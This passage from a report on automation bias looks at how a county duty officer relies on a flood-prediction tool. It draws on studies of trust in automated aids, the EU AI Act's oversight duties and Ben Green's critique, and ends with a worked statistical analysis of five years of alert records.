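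Ding and colleagues' study of the prototype had 15 users and 144 recorded steps, and was not designed to establish causes. It did reveal a flaw that a flood tool could easily share. The chatbot's trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, so the system classed every participant as too distrustful before anyone had seen an answer. It told such users they could rely on it. A flood tool that started from the vendor's national accuracy figure would similarly urge a cautious new user to trust it before it had made any predictions for her river. The score also treats acceptance as trust, so it would not distinguish an officer who agreed with the tool only after phoning the bridge from one who had checked nothing.

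### Logs, unaided exercises and rest

An office can change its own routines without buying software, but most of the changes recommended have not been tested directly. The simplest is to log each of the tool's recommendations, what the officer did and what happened next, which takes minutes per alert. The form should ask for a reason whether the officer follows or overrides the tool, because asking only about overrides would make following it the easier choice. Reviewing a sample of uneventful alerts as well as disasters takes more staff time, which is scarce in an agency with one employee.

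Officials have strong reasons to hold regular exercises without the tool. Bainbridge (1983), writing about people who supervise automated plants, pointed out that something is usually wrong with the process when a person has to take over, so she needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. The duty officer would have less skill and a heavier workload if a storm cut off the tool on her busiest night, after years in which she had hardly read a gauge. The colonoscopy study gives some reason to fear such a loss of skill, but none of the studies discussed here tested whether occasional unaided practice prevents it. Exercises would at least measure how accurate she is alone, which her county needs to know to judge whether the tool improves her decisions.

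Adding a second person is a common safeguard, but *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A second official might help more if she gave her opinion before hearing the first official's opinion or the tool's recommendation.

Rest is desirable for many reasons, but it is uncertain whether it improves officials' use of automated advice, since the students who worked with an aid after a night without sleep checked it more. Rotation shortens each officer's hours but also gives each officer less experience with the tool. If four officers share four alerts a year, each sees about one, so they have to learn how the tool behaves mainly from a shared log.

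### Legal duties and Green's objection

Some of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch first responders or to set priorities among them. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. The Copenhagen software would probably count as high-risk. A tool that recommends evacuations might not, because it neither classifies calls nor dispatches anyone.

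In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because a human overseer makes a faulty tool seem safe and takes the blame when it fails.

The spacecraft experiments support him on awareness, as they indicate that an official can know about automation bias and still show it. Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid could fail, but 80% of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault it missed. Reichenbach and colleagues told their students to cross-check every diagnosis, but a fifth of those who had not yet seen an error followed the wrong diagnosis.

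One reply is that people's ability to oversee a system can change, so offices can design for it and test it. Practice with failures cut the share of students who overlooked the first fault the system missed from 80% to 18%. In Allegheny County, experienced staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Green partly agrees, since he wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about agencies without such evidence. Green's proposal would make them wait, while the Act does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

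An office could gather some of this evidence by planting wrong recommendations in its exercises. If officers caught 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 56% to 94%. The exercises would have to include correct recommendations too, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors.

### What the duty officer's county could learn from 20 alerts

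At four alerts a year, the duty officer has 20 behind her after five years. To judge whether she follows the tool too much or too little, her county would need these records for each alert:

- her judgement before she saw the recommendation
- the recommendation, its stated confidence and the software version
- what she checked and what she found
- her decision, her reason and the time
- how high the river rose at the park

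Suppose that she already meant to evacuate on 12 of the 20 occasions, and did. These reveal little about her reliance, because the tool only confirmed her own view. On the other eight she meant to wait, and the recommendation to evacuate contradicted her:

| What she did | River flooded | River did not flood |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way and evacuated | 4 | 2 |
| Kept to her judgement and waited | 1 | 1 |

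She deferred to the tool on four of the five occasions when it was right and on two of the three when it was wrong. The Beta calculation used earlier gives 95% intervals of 36% to 96% for the first rate and 19% to 93% for the second. The chance that she is more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice is only two in three, compared with one in two if we knew nothing about her. Five years of careful records would therefore provide little evidence of whether she can tell good advice from bad.

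It is easier to tell from the records whether she relies on the tool too much or too little, because one error is so much worse than the other. With a missed flood again counted as 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the threshold for evacuating is about 5%. When she disagreed with the tool, the river flooded five times out of eight, with a 95% interval from 30% to 86%, all of it far above the threshold. She should therefore have deferred to the tool nearly every time, unless a check such as a call to the bridge gave her strong evidence against a flood. Her two needless evacuations count for 2 points, and the flood she waited through counts for 20. On this record she follows the tool slightly too little, although she acted on 18 of its 20 recommendations and an auditor might have suspected that she followed it too much.

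That conclusion could change if the county separated cloudbursts from winter floods, if the vendor had updated the tool halfway through, or if residents had begun to ignore her orders. Eight disagreements would be too few to examine any of these possibilities easily.

Pooling records across counties would help measure how well she tells good advice from bad. If officers in ten similar counties behaved as she did, the interval for the difference between 80% and 67% would run from about −7 to +34 percentage points, which still includes zero. With forty counties, it would run from about +3 to +23.

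The county also needs records of the nights without an alert. Suppose there were 500 wet nights without one in the five years, and she checked the gauges on 50. She then relied on the lack of an alert on 90% of them. Whether that was too often depends on how often the tool misses a flood. Even if the river flooded on none of the 500 nights, the tool could still miss floods at a rate as high as about 0.6% a night, or about three in the next five years.
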